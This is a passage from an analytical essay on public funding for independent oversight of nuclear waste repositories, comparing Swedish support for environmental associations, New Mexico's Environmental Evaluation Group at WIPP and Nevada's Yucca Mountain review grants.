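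Statskontoret could not fully answer the question about spending, because the follow-up did not always show what the associations had done with the money. But it concluded that the support had helped the associations take an active part in the consultations, which had broadened the examination of the issues and improved the consultations. It recommended continuing the support.

The agency also noticed that the ordinance let associations follow and assess disposal questions generally, whereas in 2004 the government and the parliamentary committee had explicitly described only taking part in consultations. The wider wording remained, but an association still had to take part in the consultations to qualify.

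The evaluation provides decent evidence that funded organisations take part more, but weaker evidence that they make a repository safer. SKB did not apply for a licence until 2011, so Statskontoret could not examine how the associations performed when the regulator and the court reviewed the full safety case. A consultation can also improve without any change to the canisters or tunnels. If the records do not show how the organisations spent the money, it is also hard to link particular payments to results.

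Statskontoret also proposed ending the support twelve months after the associations were invited to comment to the environmental court. This would give them time to write thorough comments and then wind down the work that depended on the support. The agency saw no need to pay them while they waited for the court's main hearing. Its report led to the rule that support would stop twelve months after the public announcement of the application.

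### The support ends before the hearing

SKB applied in March 2011, but the announcement did not come until 29 January 2016. The associations therefore kept their fund money until early 2017, almost six years after the application. The court held its main hearing that autumn.

The government had considered extending the support until it decided on the repository. It decided against this because the payments might look like a one-sided right to litigation costs. It later gave the same reason against paying for municipalities' work in court. Under the Environmental Code, associations cannot recover such costs from the applicant.

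However, SKB presumably pays for much of its own work on the application from the waste fund, since the fund exists to pay for disposal. If so, the fund was already supporting one side of the hearing, and ending support for the associations did not make the two sides more equal.

The government set aside up to SEK 2.5 million in the 2017 state budget for environmental organisations' work on the siting of the repository. This kept some money available in the year of the hearing, but it now came from taxes instead of the industry.

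### Copper canisters in water without oxygen

The best-known technical dispute at the hearing was about the copper canisters. SKB chose copper partly because, on the standard view, it hardly reacts with pure, oxygen-free water, and deep groundwater at Forsmark contains practically no dissolved oxygen. Both sides accept that sulphide in the groundwater corrodes copper, but they disagree about whether the water itself also corrodes it significantly.

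In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported that copper in pure, oxygen-free water gave off hydrogen. If the hydrogen came from the water, the copper must have taken up the rest of the molecule and corroded. In 2007 he published further measurements with Peter Szakálos and Gunnar Wikmark. They argued that the reaction could continue if the hydrogen escaped, and that canisters might fail much earlier than SKB had calculated.

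As hydrogen builds up around the metal, the reaction slows, and the argument depends on the hydrogen pressure at which it stops. According to standard thermodynamic data, that pressure is so low for the known copper oxides that almost no copper would corrode. For more to corrode, the copper would have to form some other stable compound, and the researchers proposed one containing hydrogen.

SKB replied that nobody had shown that such a compound existed. It paid for experiments at Uppsala University, where chemists did not find the corrosion that Hultquist had reported. Small amounts of hydrogen are hard to interpret because metals can release hydrogen absorbed during manufacture. SKB also argued that even if the reaction were real, it would do little damage in a repository, because hydrogen would escape only slowly through the clay around the canister.

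University researchers, not MKG, discovered the problem and did the later work on it. Hultquist's first paper appeared 19 years before the fund first paid environmental organisations. The support covered the associations' wages, premises and administration, not a laboratory. It could pay for staff with time to follow the research, explain why it mattered to SKB's safety case and keep raising it in consultations and written comments, which MKG did for years.

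In its opinion of 23 January 2018, the court named corrosion in oxygen-free water as one of five uncertainties about the canister. The others were pitting and cracking caused by sulphide, hydrogen making the copper brittle, and the effects of radiation on these processes. The court asked for more documentation because of these uncertainties.

In the same opinion, the court gave the clearest official praise for the organisations, writing that their participation and that of individuals had been important for examining from all sides whether the repository should be allowed. Kärnavfallsrådet quoted this a year later and added that the organisations had contributed knowledge about the reliability of the safety barriers and how the chosen site could affect plants and animals. In these statements, neither body credited the organisations with the court's conclusion on copper. The court also had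 the published research, SKB's evidence and the regulator's specialists, so it might have reached the same conclusion without MKG.

SKB sent the government a supplement on all five issues in 2019 and maintained that the canisters would last long enough. The regulator and the government were satisfied with it.

The funding mainly helped the organisations stay involved. MKG received nearly all its income between 2005 and 2021 from the waste fund or the state, and it could hardly have kept up the same work on members' donations alone. Without the funding, the scientific dispute would still have existed and somebody might still have brought it to the court, but perhaps not with a decade of preparation.

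### Yearly grants from the state budget

From 2018 the government set aside SEK 3 million a year for the organisations, and the Radiation Safety Authority distributed it. This was slightly less than the old ceiling, but it covered more work. Under the earlier fund rules, MKG could work only on spent fuel unless it found other income. With the new grant, it could also examine the repositories for other radioactive waste and the dismantling of reactors. From 2020 the grant covered international work too, including cooperation through the European network Nuclear Transparency Watch.

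MKG's work therefore followed its funding fairly closely, and the ministry says the income had steered the association's activities. A group may be free to reach any conclusion about spent fuel but have no money to study a neighbouring waste store.

The state grant had two other weaknesses. The government decided on it one year at a time, although the budget documents for 2018 and 2019 described it as "long-term" support. Associations that cannot promise a specialist work beyond the end of the year will struggle to keep one. The grant also came through the regulator, whose reviews the associations might want to criticise. The official accounts show no sign that the regulator used this to put pressure on anyone, but the Debt Office had been further removed from those reviews.

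Kärnavfallsrådet asked the government in January 2019 to restore support from the fund. It argued mainly that SKB would be building and filling the repository for decades and might change its designs, and that yearly grants did not let associations build up knowledge over such a long period. The council also considered the cost very small. Thirteen years at the ceiling of SEK 3.5 million a year would come to about SEK 45 million, or 0.03 per cent of the project's estimated total cost of SEK 150 billion.

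Local groups fared worse. The Debt Office concluded that the law did not allow municipalities to pass fund money to associations, and the government rejected Östhammar's appeal on 1 July 2021. The decision left Oss without support. It also ruled out helping participants through the municipalities, which SKB had suggested in 2004 as the proper route.

### The proposal to return to the fund

In July 2022 Sweden's environment ministry (Miljödepartementet) proposed paying the organisations from the fund again. The money would cover their work on the stepwise review and on SKB's yearly meetings about local environmental matters, and it would stop when the spent-fuel repository entered routine operation. The yearly funding limits would stay the same, but an organisation would need only 100 members instead of 1,000, the same number it needs for the right to appeal.

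The ministry tried to avoid the earlier legal objections by keeping the support narrow. It excluded the environmental permit case and any appeal against the permit, so that the fund would not pay litigation costs. It also excluded other kinds of radioactive waste and international work, because it thought these would dilute the fund's purpose. A separate state grant would pay for some of what the fund did not.

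The advisory council believed that environmental organisations might be able to appeal against the regulator's decisions in the stepwise review under the Aarhus Convention, an international agreement on public participation and access to justice in environmental matters. The ministry thought the fund might cover work on such appeals. Covering this work could have revived the dispute about litigation costs.

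The lower membership requirement would have helped smaller groups less than it appears, because an association still had to have taken part in the statutory consultations. SKB had finished those on the spent-fuel repository before it applied for a licence in 2011, so a group that residents formed after the licence decision would not have qualified even with 100 members.

### Why the government declined

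The advisory council, three county administrative boards, both host municipalities and the environmental organisations supported the proposal or had no objection to it. SKB, the power companies Vattenfall and Sydkraft Nuclear Power, and the association Kvalitativ kärnavfallsinformation opposed it. They said the environmental organisations had no designated role in the remaining process and that the industry should not have to pay for them. The Radiation Safety Authority wanted the government to clarify the organisations' role before restoring the funding.

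The government sided with the opponents in its bill of November 2023. It reasoned that the support had served to examine disposal from all sides and to increase public insight and trust. Now that the site was approved, it argued, the process had entered a new, more technical phase, which the public could largely follow through the municipalities. Under the same bill, the municipalities would receive money for more kinds of work.

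The technical nature of the phase is an odd reason against funding, because an unpaid association can do less without a specialist as the questions become more technical. The associations' lack of a defined role is also a weak reason. No law gave the municipalities a defined role in the stepwise review either, and the government said in the same bill that this was no obstacle to paying them.

A better argument for treating the two differently is that a municipality represents all its residents and has to deal with the repository whether it wants to or not, while an association chooses its cause. A government could reasonably decide that compulsory fees should support only the elected body. But a municipality that has approved a repository and expects investment from it may be slow to look for reasons to doubt it. And a council that wanted a more critical review could not use fund money to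 pay a local environmental group for one.

The Left Party and the Green Party asked parliament to restore the support. In May 2024 the defence committee recommended rejecting both motions. Only the two parties behind the motions entered reservations on this point. The Social Democrats and the Centre Party did not, although they wanted more money for municipalities.

### What is left

According to the government's bill, the Radiation Safety Authority awarded the earmarked grants until the end of 2023. For later funding, the government directed the associations to the Environmental Protection Agency's general grants for work towards Sweden's national environmental objectives. One of those objectives is a safe radiation environment, so work on nuclear waste can qualify. But MKG and Milkas would have to compete with organisations working on other issues, such as forests and the sea. The agency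 distributed about SEK 35 million in these grants in 2020, and the recipients and amounts can change from year to year.

The regulator, SSM, has meanwhile been considering how to talk with people outside the formal licensing process. *Including local stakeholder participation in the regulatory mission* (2025), a report SSM commissioned, explains that after the licence decision SSM needed to consider new forms of dialogue for the construction and operation of the repository, mainly for local residents but also for non-governmental organisations. Organisations need funding to study the safety report if they are to make good use of such meetings.

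The Financing Act still allows support for associations, but only for the siting of facilities for spent fuel, so it does not cover the planned repository for long-lived low- and intermediate-level waste. The provision could matter again if Sweden builds new reactors and has to find another site for their spent fuel, although the present fund covers only waste from existing reactors.

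## New Mexico: a standing review group at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

From 1978 to 2004, a small group of scientists in New Mexico, the Environmental Evaluation Group (EEG), reviewed a federal nuclear waste repository with money from the US Department of Energy, which was building it. The review began about two decades before the repository opened, and the group closed when the department stopped paying. EEG had a permanent scientific staff, a laboratory and a legal right to see the department's data, none of which the Swedish waste fund provided to Östhammar.

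The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), in the south-east of the state, is a repository for waste from nuclear weapons work, such as clothing, tools, rags and residues contaminated with plutonium. *Evaluation of the Long-Term Integrity of WIPP*, by Chaturvedi, Lee and other members of the group's staff, describes the design. The waste lies 655 metres down in a thick bed of salt. The drums are expected to corrode and collapse within a few years, so containment depends mainly on the salt. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates long-term safety at WIPP, requires the Department to assess how well the site will isolate the waste for 10,000 years, which is less than half the 24,000-year half-life of plutonium-239.

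### Money from the Department, protection from the Department

At first the group was part of New Mexico's health and environment department, and the Department of Energy paid for it through a contract with the state. In 1981 the state's attorney general, Jeff Bingaman, sued the Department over WIPP. On 1 July the two sides signed a settlement and a separate agreement on consultation and cooperation. The second agreement required the Department to "assist the State in obtaining the resources necessary" for a meaningful independent review, according to *DOE Threatens to Cut Funding for Independent WIPP Oversight Group*, an article by the New Mexico campaign group Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety. This wording was looser than a promise to pay, and that became important in 2004.

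The state's lawsuit also gave some force to the group's advice, which was not binding on its own. The Department had declared in 1981 that it had studied the site adequately. EEG disagreed and recommended more field and laboratory work, and the Department accepted those recommendations as part of the settlement.

In 1988 Congress assigned the group to the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology, a state university, and later renewed the arrangement twice. The move made the reviewers somewhat more independent of the state government, which had its own dealings with the Department over roads, permits and payments.

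The U.S. Congress' *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Land Withdrawal Act* (1992) then required the Department to give the group "free and timely access to data" on health, safety and the environment, to share preliminary reports and, where practicable, to let EEG staff sit in on meetings with expert panels. The group could publish its own analyses of nearly everything the Department planned to do at WIPP. The right to preliminary reports was probably the most useful of these provisions, because reviewers who see a draft can object before the implementer commits to a design.

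According to the Southwest Research and Information Center, which now hosts the group's reports online, the Department did not select EEG's staff, control its choice of issues or approve its reports before publication. The center is not neutral, since it campaigns against expanding WIPP, but the EPA also described the group's evaluations as independent of both the EPA and the Department.

The weak point was the budget, which the Department set at its own discretion.

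### Who worked there

EEG had 14 staff in two offices in December 2001 and 17 in October 2003. Eleven of the 17 did scientific or technical work, among them a chemical engineer, a geologic engineer and two health physicists (specialists in radiation protection). The rest were administrators, secretaries and a librarian. In its last years, the group had about $1.5 million to $2 million a year in funding.

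The group also sampled air, water and soil around WIPP from 1985, years before any waste arrived. Without that baseline, nobody could have distinguished a later leak from radioactivity that was already there.

The group also hired outsiders when it lacked the right expertise. In 2001 the Department proposed seven changes to the concrete seals that would close off filled sections of the repository. EEG contracted a mining engineer and a materials engineer to examine them (Allen, Silva and colleagues, 2001, *Evaluation of Proposed Panel Closure Modifications at WIPP*). The group accepted five of the changes. One replaced a 12-foot explosion wall with a 4-foot construction wall, because the concrete bulkhead would withstand a methane explosion on its own. The group accepted local river rock in the concrete only if the Department could show it would cause no problems. It opposed letting the contractor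 leave steel forms inside the concrete, since water could leak along them.

The Department had withdrawn the proposals before the review came out, but it expected to return to them, so the group published anyway. The group accepted five of the seven changes, so it is hard to describe as an opponent of the project. It had also expressed confidence in the WIPP site itself in 1983, while asking for more work on the geology.

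### Pressurised brine

The group's best-known finding concerned pockets of brine in the rock beneath the salt. The brine is under enough pressure to rise to the surface through an open borehole. It could endanger WIPP only if someone drilled into it, but the region is rich in oil, gas and potash, and people may still be drilling there long after everyone has forgotten the repository.

A future oil company could unknowingly drill through the repository and hit brine about 244 metres below it. The brine would rush up the hole and could pass through the crushed drums, dissolving some of the plutonium. Some of the contaminated brine might reach the surface, and some might enter the Culebra, a water-bearing layer of fractured rock about 435 metres above the waste, and spread sideways.

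*Twenty Years of Independent Scientific Oversight of WIPP*, by Robert Neill, who directed the group, and Chaturvedi, gives the group's account of what happened. The Department's scientists already knew that brine was a danger. A borehole had struck it in 1975 at an earlier site, and they had moved the project 11 kilometres as a result. They planned to put the repository in the northern part of the new site, where a borehole called WIPP-12 had stopped in 1978 at 834.5 metres, the bottom of the salt formation that would hold the waste.

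In 1981 EEG recommended drilling the borehole deeper. The drillers went down another 363 metres in November and December, and at 919.5 metres they struck pressurised brine and hydrogen sulphide gas. EEG then recommended moving the repository, and the Department shifted it 2 kilometres south. Excavation did not begin until 1982, so the Department could move the repository by changing its plans. Moving it a few years later would have been far more expensive.

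Neill and Chaturvedi concede that the brine reservoir appears to extend under the repository's present location too, but they defend the move by arguing that the rock to the south is less disturbed. I think the larger benefit was that the Department had to plan for the brine. In January 1982, about a month after WIPP-12 struck brine, the group published estimates of the radiation doses from such a drilling accident. The Department's later safety case included drilling scenarios with a brine pocket under the waste.

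They went on arguing about how likely this was. In its 1996 application to the EPA, the Department assumed an 8 per cent chance that a borehole through the waste would also hit brine. It based this figure mainly on records of 354 wells in the area, where drillers had reported brine in 27. Chaturvedi and colleagues objected that drillers had no duty to report brine and usually regarded it as a nuisance while drilling for something deeper. If only half of the encounters had been recorded, the true rate would have been about 15 per cent. Chaturvedi and colleagues also cited an electromagnetic survey that indicated brine beneath the repository.

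The size of the reservoir was also in dispute. An earlier study for the Department had put the WIPP-12 reservoir at 2.7 million cubic metres, but the application assumed between 32,000 and 160,000 for a reservoir under the repository. The Department argued that other drilling nearby would have drained anything larger. The group found this unconvincing, and it is odd for a safety case to rely on other people drilling in the right places first.

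### The transport container

Waste travels to WIPP by road from weapons sites in other states, so a poor container puts many people at risk who live nowhere near the repository. Plutonium does most harm inside the body. According to Neill's 1999 testimony, summarised in Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *The Presentation by the New Mexico Environmental Evaluation Group (EEG)*, much of the waste consists of particles small enough to inhale. If a lorry crashes and its container splits, those particles can get into the air.

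Double containment means putting one sealed vessel inside another, so that the contents stay sealed in if one vessel fails. Federal rules required it for shipments above a certain amount of plutonium. In 1986, EEG documented that the Department's first design, a rectangular box called TRUPACT, did not comply. The group also found that pressure was a problem, because radiation breaks down organic material in the waste and produces gases such as hydrogen, which can build up in a sealed container.

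According to the group, the Department resisted for several years. It had a serious argument that a second vessel would take up space and add weight, so each lorry would carry less waste and more lorries would be on the road. More people might then die in ordinary traffic accidents than the second vessel would save from plutonium.

The argument depended on the container being a box. The Department eventually switched to a cylindrical design, TRUPACT-II, which had double containment and carried more drums per shipment, 42 instead of 36. WIPP has room for roughly 850,000 drums of the less radioactive kind of waste, so filling that space with full loads would take about 3,400 fewer trips with the new container. Neill and Chaturvedi add that it was cheaper to make and maintain.

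### How far the group's claims hold up

Both stories come from people who worked for EEG and had an interest in showing that it was worth its budget. The physical facts are not seriously in doubt, but it is harder to check how much credit EEG deserves.

The best outside evidence of EEG's influence comes from the Department of Energy, which the group was criticising. The Department's *Title 40 CFR Part 191 Subparts B and C Compliance Recertification Application* (2004) says that EEG's involvement led to "substantial changes" in the project and a considerable amount of extra testing and analysis. That sentence doesn't mention the repository's move or the container, so it supports the group's general claim more than its specific ones. The 1992 act requires the Department to use only container designs certified by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which confirms that Congress wanted an outside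 check, but not that EEG was the reason for the redesign.

The Department was also fairly strict about which reports counted. It judged that 26 of the group's first 86 appeared to qualify as peer reviews relevant to its applications, and treated most of the others as outside the scope or as a different kind of work. It rated EEG independent, recording as its reason that EEG "was created to provide an independent technical review". The Department's question was whether the reviewers had enough freedom from funding considerations, and this reason doesn't answer it.

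Oil companies often pump water into ageing fields to push out more oil, and EEG worried that the water could travel through the rock layers and into WIPP. It held a workshop on this in 1995, and the Department responded to the resulting report by adding fluid injection to the scenarios in its 1996 safety case. This was a smaller change than moving a repository, but in this case the Department itself confirms that EEG's recommendation led to it.

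The EPA sided with the Department and accepted its analysis of fluid injection. In March 1998 EEG published a long list of remaining objections, covering plutonium chemistry, rock fracturing and several kinds of drilling. The EPA still certified WIPP that May and has continued to certify it since. According to the National Academies, the private institution that advises the US government on science, the calculated releases after human intrusion are within the legal limits.

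The National Academies' reviews also make it harder to tell how much credit EEG deserves. The Department's application lists a series of reviews of WIPP by an Academies panel, including one covering July 1978 to July 1982, the period in which the drillers deepened WIPP-12. So the Department had at least two scientific advisers when it moved the repository. EEG itself shared the credit in one case. For years the Department planned to put some waste underground as an experiment before showing that the site met the disposal standards. It dropped the plan in 1993 after the group "and other reviewers", as Neill and Chaturvedi put it, urged it to.

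My reading is that EEG did change the project, though probably with more help than its own history suggests.

### How the money ran out

The Las Vegas Sun (2004) reported EEG's budget for its final years. A five-year contract starting in fiscal 2000 set it at slightly more than $1.5 million. The group complained that this was too little for the work, and in fiscal 2002 the Department raised it to $2 million. In April 2003 the Department announced a cut to $918,000. After some argument, the Department paid $1.6 million for that year and let the group borrow against its 2004 allocation to keep its staff. The Department then set the 2004 allocation at $1.5 million. EEG's payroll was designed for a $2 million budget, and the group had already spent part of the 2004 money, so it could operate only until the end of April 2004.

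The Department blamed financial mismanagement by the group. In *Independent Oversight of Radioactive Waste Management*, Timm and Fox (2010) also attribute the contract's end to "inadequate fiscal management and control". They worked for PECOS, the company that later won the oversight contract, so they had an interest in supporting this explanation.

The charge has some merit. The group had more staff in October 2003 than in December 2001, even though the Department had told it six months earlier to expect less than half its budget. A cautious manager would have started cutting. But the Department had changed the figure repeatedly and had agreed to the borrowing that emptied the account. The allegation, as reported, includes no specific theft or misspending by the group.

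New Mexico's politicians mostly defended EEG. Tom Udall, a congressman, thought the Department could have found the money if it had wanted to, and said its people had "never really liked the EEG or its independence". Bingaman, by then a US senator, hoped the Department would fund the group for the rest of the year. Governor Bill Richardson, a former Energy Secretary, said EEG had criticised many things the Department did and saw no reason why such a critic shouldn't exist.

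Campaigners suspected that the Department had closed EEG to silence it. At the time, the Department wanted to send highly radioactive tank sludge to WIPP, which the state opposed, and the EPA was about to decide whether to recertify the repository. A senator had also proposed ending the state's power to inspect waste containers before disposal. EEG's opinion mattered somewhat in the inspection dispute. In a letter on the Department of Energy's website, an outside institute was asked to review whether the group's publications supported dropping the checks. None of this proves the campaigners right, but an implementer that can end its reviewer's contract will face this suspicion whatever its reasons.

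EEG's closure also came at an awkward time for the Department. In its March 2004 recertification application, the Department praised EEG's work and wrote that the group "continues to be funded by the DOE". EEG held a workshop on the tank waste on 16 March, but closed before it could finish the report. When the Department again proposed sending that waste to the plant in 2013, two of the scientists who had run the workshop put together a summary from the material they had.

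The 1992 act offered another possible source of money. It authorised payments to New Mexico of $20 million a year for 15 years from the first shipment of waste, and allowed part of this to go to independent environmental assessment. EEG would have cost less than a tenth of the annual payment. But Congress still had to appropriate the money, and the state may have had other plans for whatever it received. Officials in Nevada, who were fighting the Department over Yucca Mountain, took EEG's closure as a warning against making any such deal.

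### Oversight after 2004

The Oversight Bureau of the state's environment department took over the group's radiation monitoring. The bureau is funded by a Department of Energy grant, has no regulatory power, and also monitors other federal sites in New Mexico. A New Mexico State University centre, which worked without direct oversight by the Department of Energy, had monitored the area around WIPP since before the first waste arrived and continued to do so.

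The Department hired PECOS for technical review in 2005, after public concern about the gap. Timm and Fox write that the company had to be independent of both the Department and the regulators, and that it had submitted nearly a dozen reports by 2010. One report concerned the massive walls meant to seal filled sections of the repository. PECOS concluded that the Department had greatly overestimated the risk of contamination and that building the walls would endanger workers more than it would protect anyone.

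That may well be right, and EEG had also been willing to drop an unnecessary wall. PECOS produced two or three reports a year and EEG three or four, but they differed in whom they worked for. EEG belonged to a state university, reported regularly to state legislators and gave its reports away free. PECOS was a private contractor that delivered its reports to the Department. Even Timm and Fox say that, before WIPP opened, people saw EEG as more willing than the Department or the regulators to listen to the public.

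### The release of 2014

In early 2014 radioactive material escaped into the air underground at WIPP, and the repository closed for nearly three years. In April, Common Dreams (2014) reported that nineteen shipments that had already arrived were stuck in a building at the surface. In the article, the campaigner Don Hancock called an official report on the accident "filled with deficiencies". He said people had long complained about management, oversight and a bad safety culture at WIPP, but he did not blame the loss of EEG.

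The group had worked on related problems. It had studied the underground air monitors for years, and by its own account this led the Department to replace them. The Department also relocated the monitors that switch the exhaust air to filters, putting them closer to where workers place the waste. Neill testified in 1999 that inspectors had opened drums intended for an earlier experiment and found 58 per cent wrongly described, for reasons that included free liquids and pressurised containers. EEG also claimed to be the only body that reviewed the Department's operational safety reports in detail.

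But WIPP operated for almost ten years without EEG before anything escaped. To blame the release on EEG's closure, one would have to identify a check that lapsed in 2004 and would have caught the fault, and then show that the Department would have acted on the warning. The EPA and the Department had rejected many of EEG's earlier warnings. In 2010 Timm and Fox made the opposite argument, citing WIPP's ten-year safety record as evidence that independent oversight worked. That argument is no stronger, because EEG no longer existed for about half of that period.

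Calls to bring the group back came later, in response to the Department's plan to dilute surplus weapons plutonium and bury it at WIPP. The National Academies' *Independent Reviews, Environmental Assessments Needed to Build Trust and Inform DOE NNSA's* (2018) recommended that, if the plan went ahead, an independent review body be restarted to represent New Mexico's concerns, with a second team alongside it. The National Academies' *DOE Plan to Dilute and Dispose of Surplus Plutonium at New Mexico* (2020) named EEG as the body to reinstate and warned that the new waste would fundamentally change the nature of WIPP.

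The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Energy's Plans for Disposal of Surplus Plutonium* (2020) lists Matthew Silva, EEG's director in its last years, as a member of the committee, so the recommendation was not entirely an outside view. The committee also had a new reason to consider drilling near WIPP, a subject EEG had worked on. Geologists had recently identified the area around WIPP as having the largest oil and gas reserves in the United States, and the wells around the site were getting closer together.

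## Nevada: review money for the state and counties around Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain is a ridge of volcanic rock in the Nevada desert, about 160 kilometres north-west of Las Vegas, where the Department of Energy planned to bury the country's spent reactor fuel. Congress promised Nevada money to examine the plan, and the state, which opposed the repository, used much of it to look for problems with the site. Nye County, where the mountain is, was more open to the project. It used federal money to drill wells, and the Department came to depend on them for part of its safety case.

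### What section 116 pays for

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 created a federal waste fund from fees on nuclear waste and directed the Department of Energy to look for repository sites in several states. In December 1987 Congress told the Department to investigate only Yucca Mountain and made Nevada the only state that could receive further review money.

Section 116 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the Department to make grants to Nevada and to any "affected unit of local government". They can use the money for five things:

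- reviewing the Department's work at Yucca Mountain for its possible effects on the economy, society, health, safety and the environment;
- preparing a request for help with those effects;
- monitoring, testing or evaluating the Department's investigation of the site;
- informing Nevada residents about what the state, the Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which would license the repository, are doing;
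- asking the Department for information and sending it comments and recommendations.

The third item goes well beyond anything the Swedish fund paid for, because it lets a host take its own measurements. The grants cannot pay for salaries or travel that the state or county would normally cover, but they can pay for someone hired specifically for the project.

Other parts of section 116 provide for help with the project's effects and for yearly payments equal to the tax that Nevada and the local governments could have charged on the project. Those payments are closer to compensation than to capacity funding.

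*Participation of States*, a copy of the section with its definitions, defines an "affected unit" as the local government with jurisdiction over the site, plus any neighbouring local governments the Energy Secretary chooses to add. Inyo County in California qualified as a neighbour, although California itself did not qualify.

Nevada also had a veto, but Congress could override it. After the President recommended the site, the governor or legislature had 60 days to send Congress a notice of disapproval with reasons. The governor did so on 8 April 2002, and a resolution approving the site became law on 23 July, about 15 weeks later.

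The veto was more useful for obtaining research money. In December 1985 a federal appeals court struck down Department guidelines that limited the state's own testing. The court reasoned that Nevada could not give informed reasons for rejecting a site without studying it. The state's tests had to be scientifically justifiable, use competent contractors and not unreasonably delay the Department's work. The ruling was much more generous than the approach in Sweden, where a stronger veto was a reason to keep the funding narrow.

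### A right that depends on a yearly vote

The Department can spend only as much of the waste fund as Congress appropriates, so although Nevada has a right to a grant, the amount depends on what Congress votes for that year. The General Accounting Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, reported the early sums in two audits, *DOE Needs to Ensure Nevada's Conformance With Grant Requirements* (1990) and *Nevada's Use of Nuclear Waste Grant Funds* (1996).

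| Period | Federal grants to the state of Nevada |
|---|---|
| March–September 1983 | $0.35 million |
| October 1983–February 1985 | $0.65 million |
| February 1985–April 1986 | $1.9 million |
| May 1986–February 1987 | $4.4 million |
| March 1987–June 1988 | $14 million |
| July 1988–June 1989 | $11 million |
| Fiscal year 1990 | $5 million, plus up to $6 million at the Energy Secretary's discretion |
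| Fiscal years 1991–1995 | about $25 million in total |
| Fiscal year 1996 | nothing |

The grants rose from $50,000 a month in 1983 to more than $900,000 a month in 1988–89. Nevada had asked for more than twice as much that year, $23.1 million. Congress was worried about the rising cost and how the state was using the money. For 1988–89, it limited spending on socioeconomic studies and transport studies to $1.5 million each. The arrangement for 1990 put the Energy Secretary, whose department was building the repository, in charge of more than half of the money the state could receive.

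The Department's budgeting was not much better suited to the task. For 1990 it asked for $15 million for Nevada. According to *Nuclear waste; DOE's budgeting process for grants to Nevada needs revision*, it reached that figure by raising the previous year's grant in proportion to the increase it wanted for its own work at the site. It makes some sense for the reviewers' budget to grow with the project, but nobody had based the figure on what needed reviewing. The state's applications also arrived too late for the Department to use them to prepare the budget.

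In 1996 Congress gave the repository programme a lump sum but, according to the accompanying committee reports, none of it was for the state or local governments, even though Section 116 had not changed. Nye County was receiving federal money again by 1997, but gaps like this disrupt research that takes years, since a university team monitoring earthquakes, for example, cannot later record the ones it missed.

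In the last year before the gap, Nevada spent $5.4 million. Science took $2.26 million of it:

- $500,000 for a company to investigate hazards to groundwater;
- about $411,000 for the University of Nevada at Reno to study faults and earthquakes;
- about $393,000 for a firm of hydrologists;
- about $158,000 for the University of Nevada at Las Vegas to study the risk of volcanic eruptions.

The rest of the science budget included about $260,000 for hydrology at Nevada's Desert Research Institute and about $235,000 for a review of the repository's engineering. The state also paid ten outside academics a total of roughly $51,000 to review its socioeconomic study. This was sensible, because the state had a clear interest in the outcome and could expect the Department to doubt its research.

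### The bans, and how Nevada read them

Congress tightened the rules almost every time it renewed the funding. From 1989, Nevada could not use the grants to lobby or influence legislation. In 1991 Congress also banned their use for litigation, although a court had already ruled in 1987 that the grants did not cover it. In 1993 it banned most campaigning with other states and limited the state's grant to "oversight", which it narrowed to "scientific" oversight a year later.

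The 1990 audit found that the state had misspent about $1 million, or about 3 per cent, of the $32.3 million in grants it had received by June 1989. The state had spent up to $608,000 on lobbying and up to $75,000 on lawsuits against the Department. It had also used $275,000 to pay the previous year's bills and exceeded its limit on socioeconomic studies by about $96,000. GAO concluded that Nevada had spent most of the money properly, mainly on independent studies and technical advice.

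Nevada's nuclear waste agency had hired a law firm in Washington, D.C. that was registered as a lobbyist. The agency's executive director argued that the act required the state to deal with Congress and that providing information was not lobbying, which he called a "grey area". This defence was hard to reconcile with his memorandum of October 1987, which described the firm's activities as "clearly in the area of lobbying".

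His stronger complaint was that Nevada had to get its money from the Department, the agency it was overseeing, and that the Department used its control of the grants to try to influence this oversight. Senator J. Bennett Johnston, who requested the audit, had been a leading supporter of confining the search to Nevada. This helps explain why state officials saw the audit as part of the fight over Yucca Mountain, though it doesn't make the auditors' figures wrong.

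The Department had been lax. When it added a ban on lobbying to the 1987 grant agreement, Nevada crossed out the clause, signed the rest and sent it back. The Department did not accept the change but released the money anyway. It eventually recovered only the $75,000 for litigation, by deducting it from a later grant. It accepted the state's explanation for $395,000 of the lobbying spending, decided not to pursue $275,000, and could find no record of a decision on the remaining $309,000.

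From 1992 the Department paid Nevada directly, and the state certified afterwards that it had followed the rules. Congress made this change at the Department's request, partly to improve relations between the Department and the state. Nevada then had to describe its planned work in no more than two pages, and it submitted the same description every year. The Department could hardly have checked the state's spending as thoroughly as Sweden's Debt Office checks expenses, because an implementer that questions its critic's expenses looks as though it is trying to silence the critic.

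In 1996 the auditors looked at a narrower part of the budget, public information and legal services. They objected to some of the work under two contracts worth $697,000 that the state had used to campaign against the repository nationwide. One contractor had made a videotape intended to influence a bill in Congress. They also objected to about $1,600 of the cost of a 12-day, six-city tour in which state officials told the media how nuclear waste might travel through their areas.

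Nevada insisted that all of this was allowed. Its executive director said that Nevadans got their news from many places, so informing them required contact with people outside the state, and that Nevada needed to know how other states would react to its choice of transport routes. GAO noted that the officials on the tour had met journalists, not transport experts. The state's argument is more reasonable for route planning than for the videotape. But the act provides money for informing "Nevada residents", and only a generous reading would include six cities in other states.

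The complaints continued after funding resumed. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Use of Oversight Funds by the State of Nevada* (2005) identified $1.2 million in questionable costs at the state and at Nye, Lincoln and Clark counties, including spending on litigation and on influencing legislation. Some of the spending was questionable only because the paperwork did not clearly connect it to oversight. According to the Las Vegas Sun, Clark County strongly denied misspending its share, about $163,000, and planned to appeal. The Inspector General's office had explained in an earlier report that it was auditing the local governments because a House committee required it.

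These audits are good evidence that a hostile state will test the limits on how it can spend its grant. They provide much less evidence about whether the research was good, because the auditors were checking what the money was spent on.

### What Nye County measured inside the mountain

Nye County had its own grant, its own scientists and the right to keep a representative at the site. The main aims of its research programme were to investigate questions that could greatly affect safety and to find subjects the Department was neglecting.

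Nye County drilled its first borehole at Yucca Mountain in December 1995 and put instruments in it and in an existing Department borehole. The county's *Annual Report* for 1997–98 describes the work. Sensors at several depths recorded temperature and air pressure, partly to see how the Department's tunnelling disturbed the rock. The county also placed instruments inside the Department's tunnels to measure temperature, pressure, humidity and wind speed. Fresh air from the tunnel ventilation dries the rock, and the county wanted to know whether this could affect the repository. It was also studying whether a repository with natural ventilation might work better than the Department's design.

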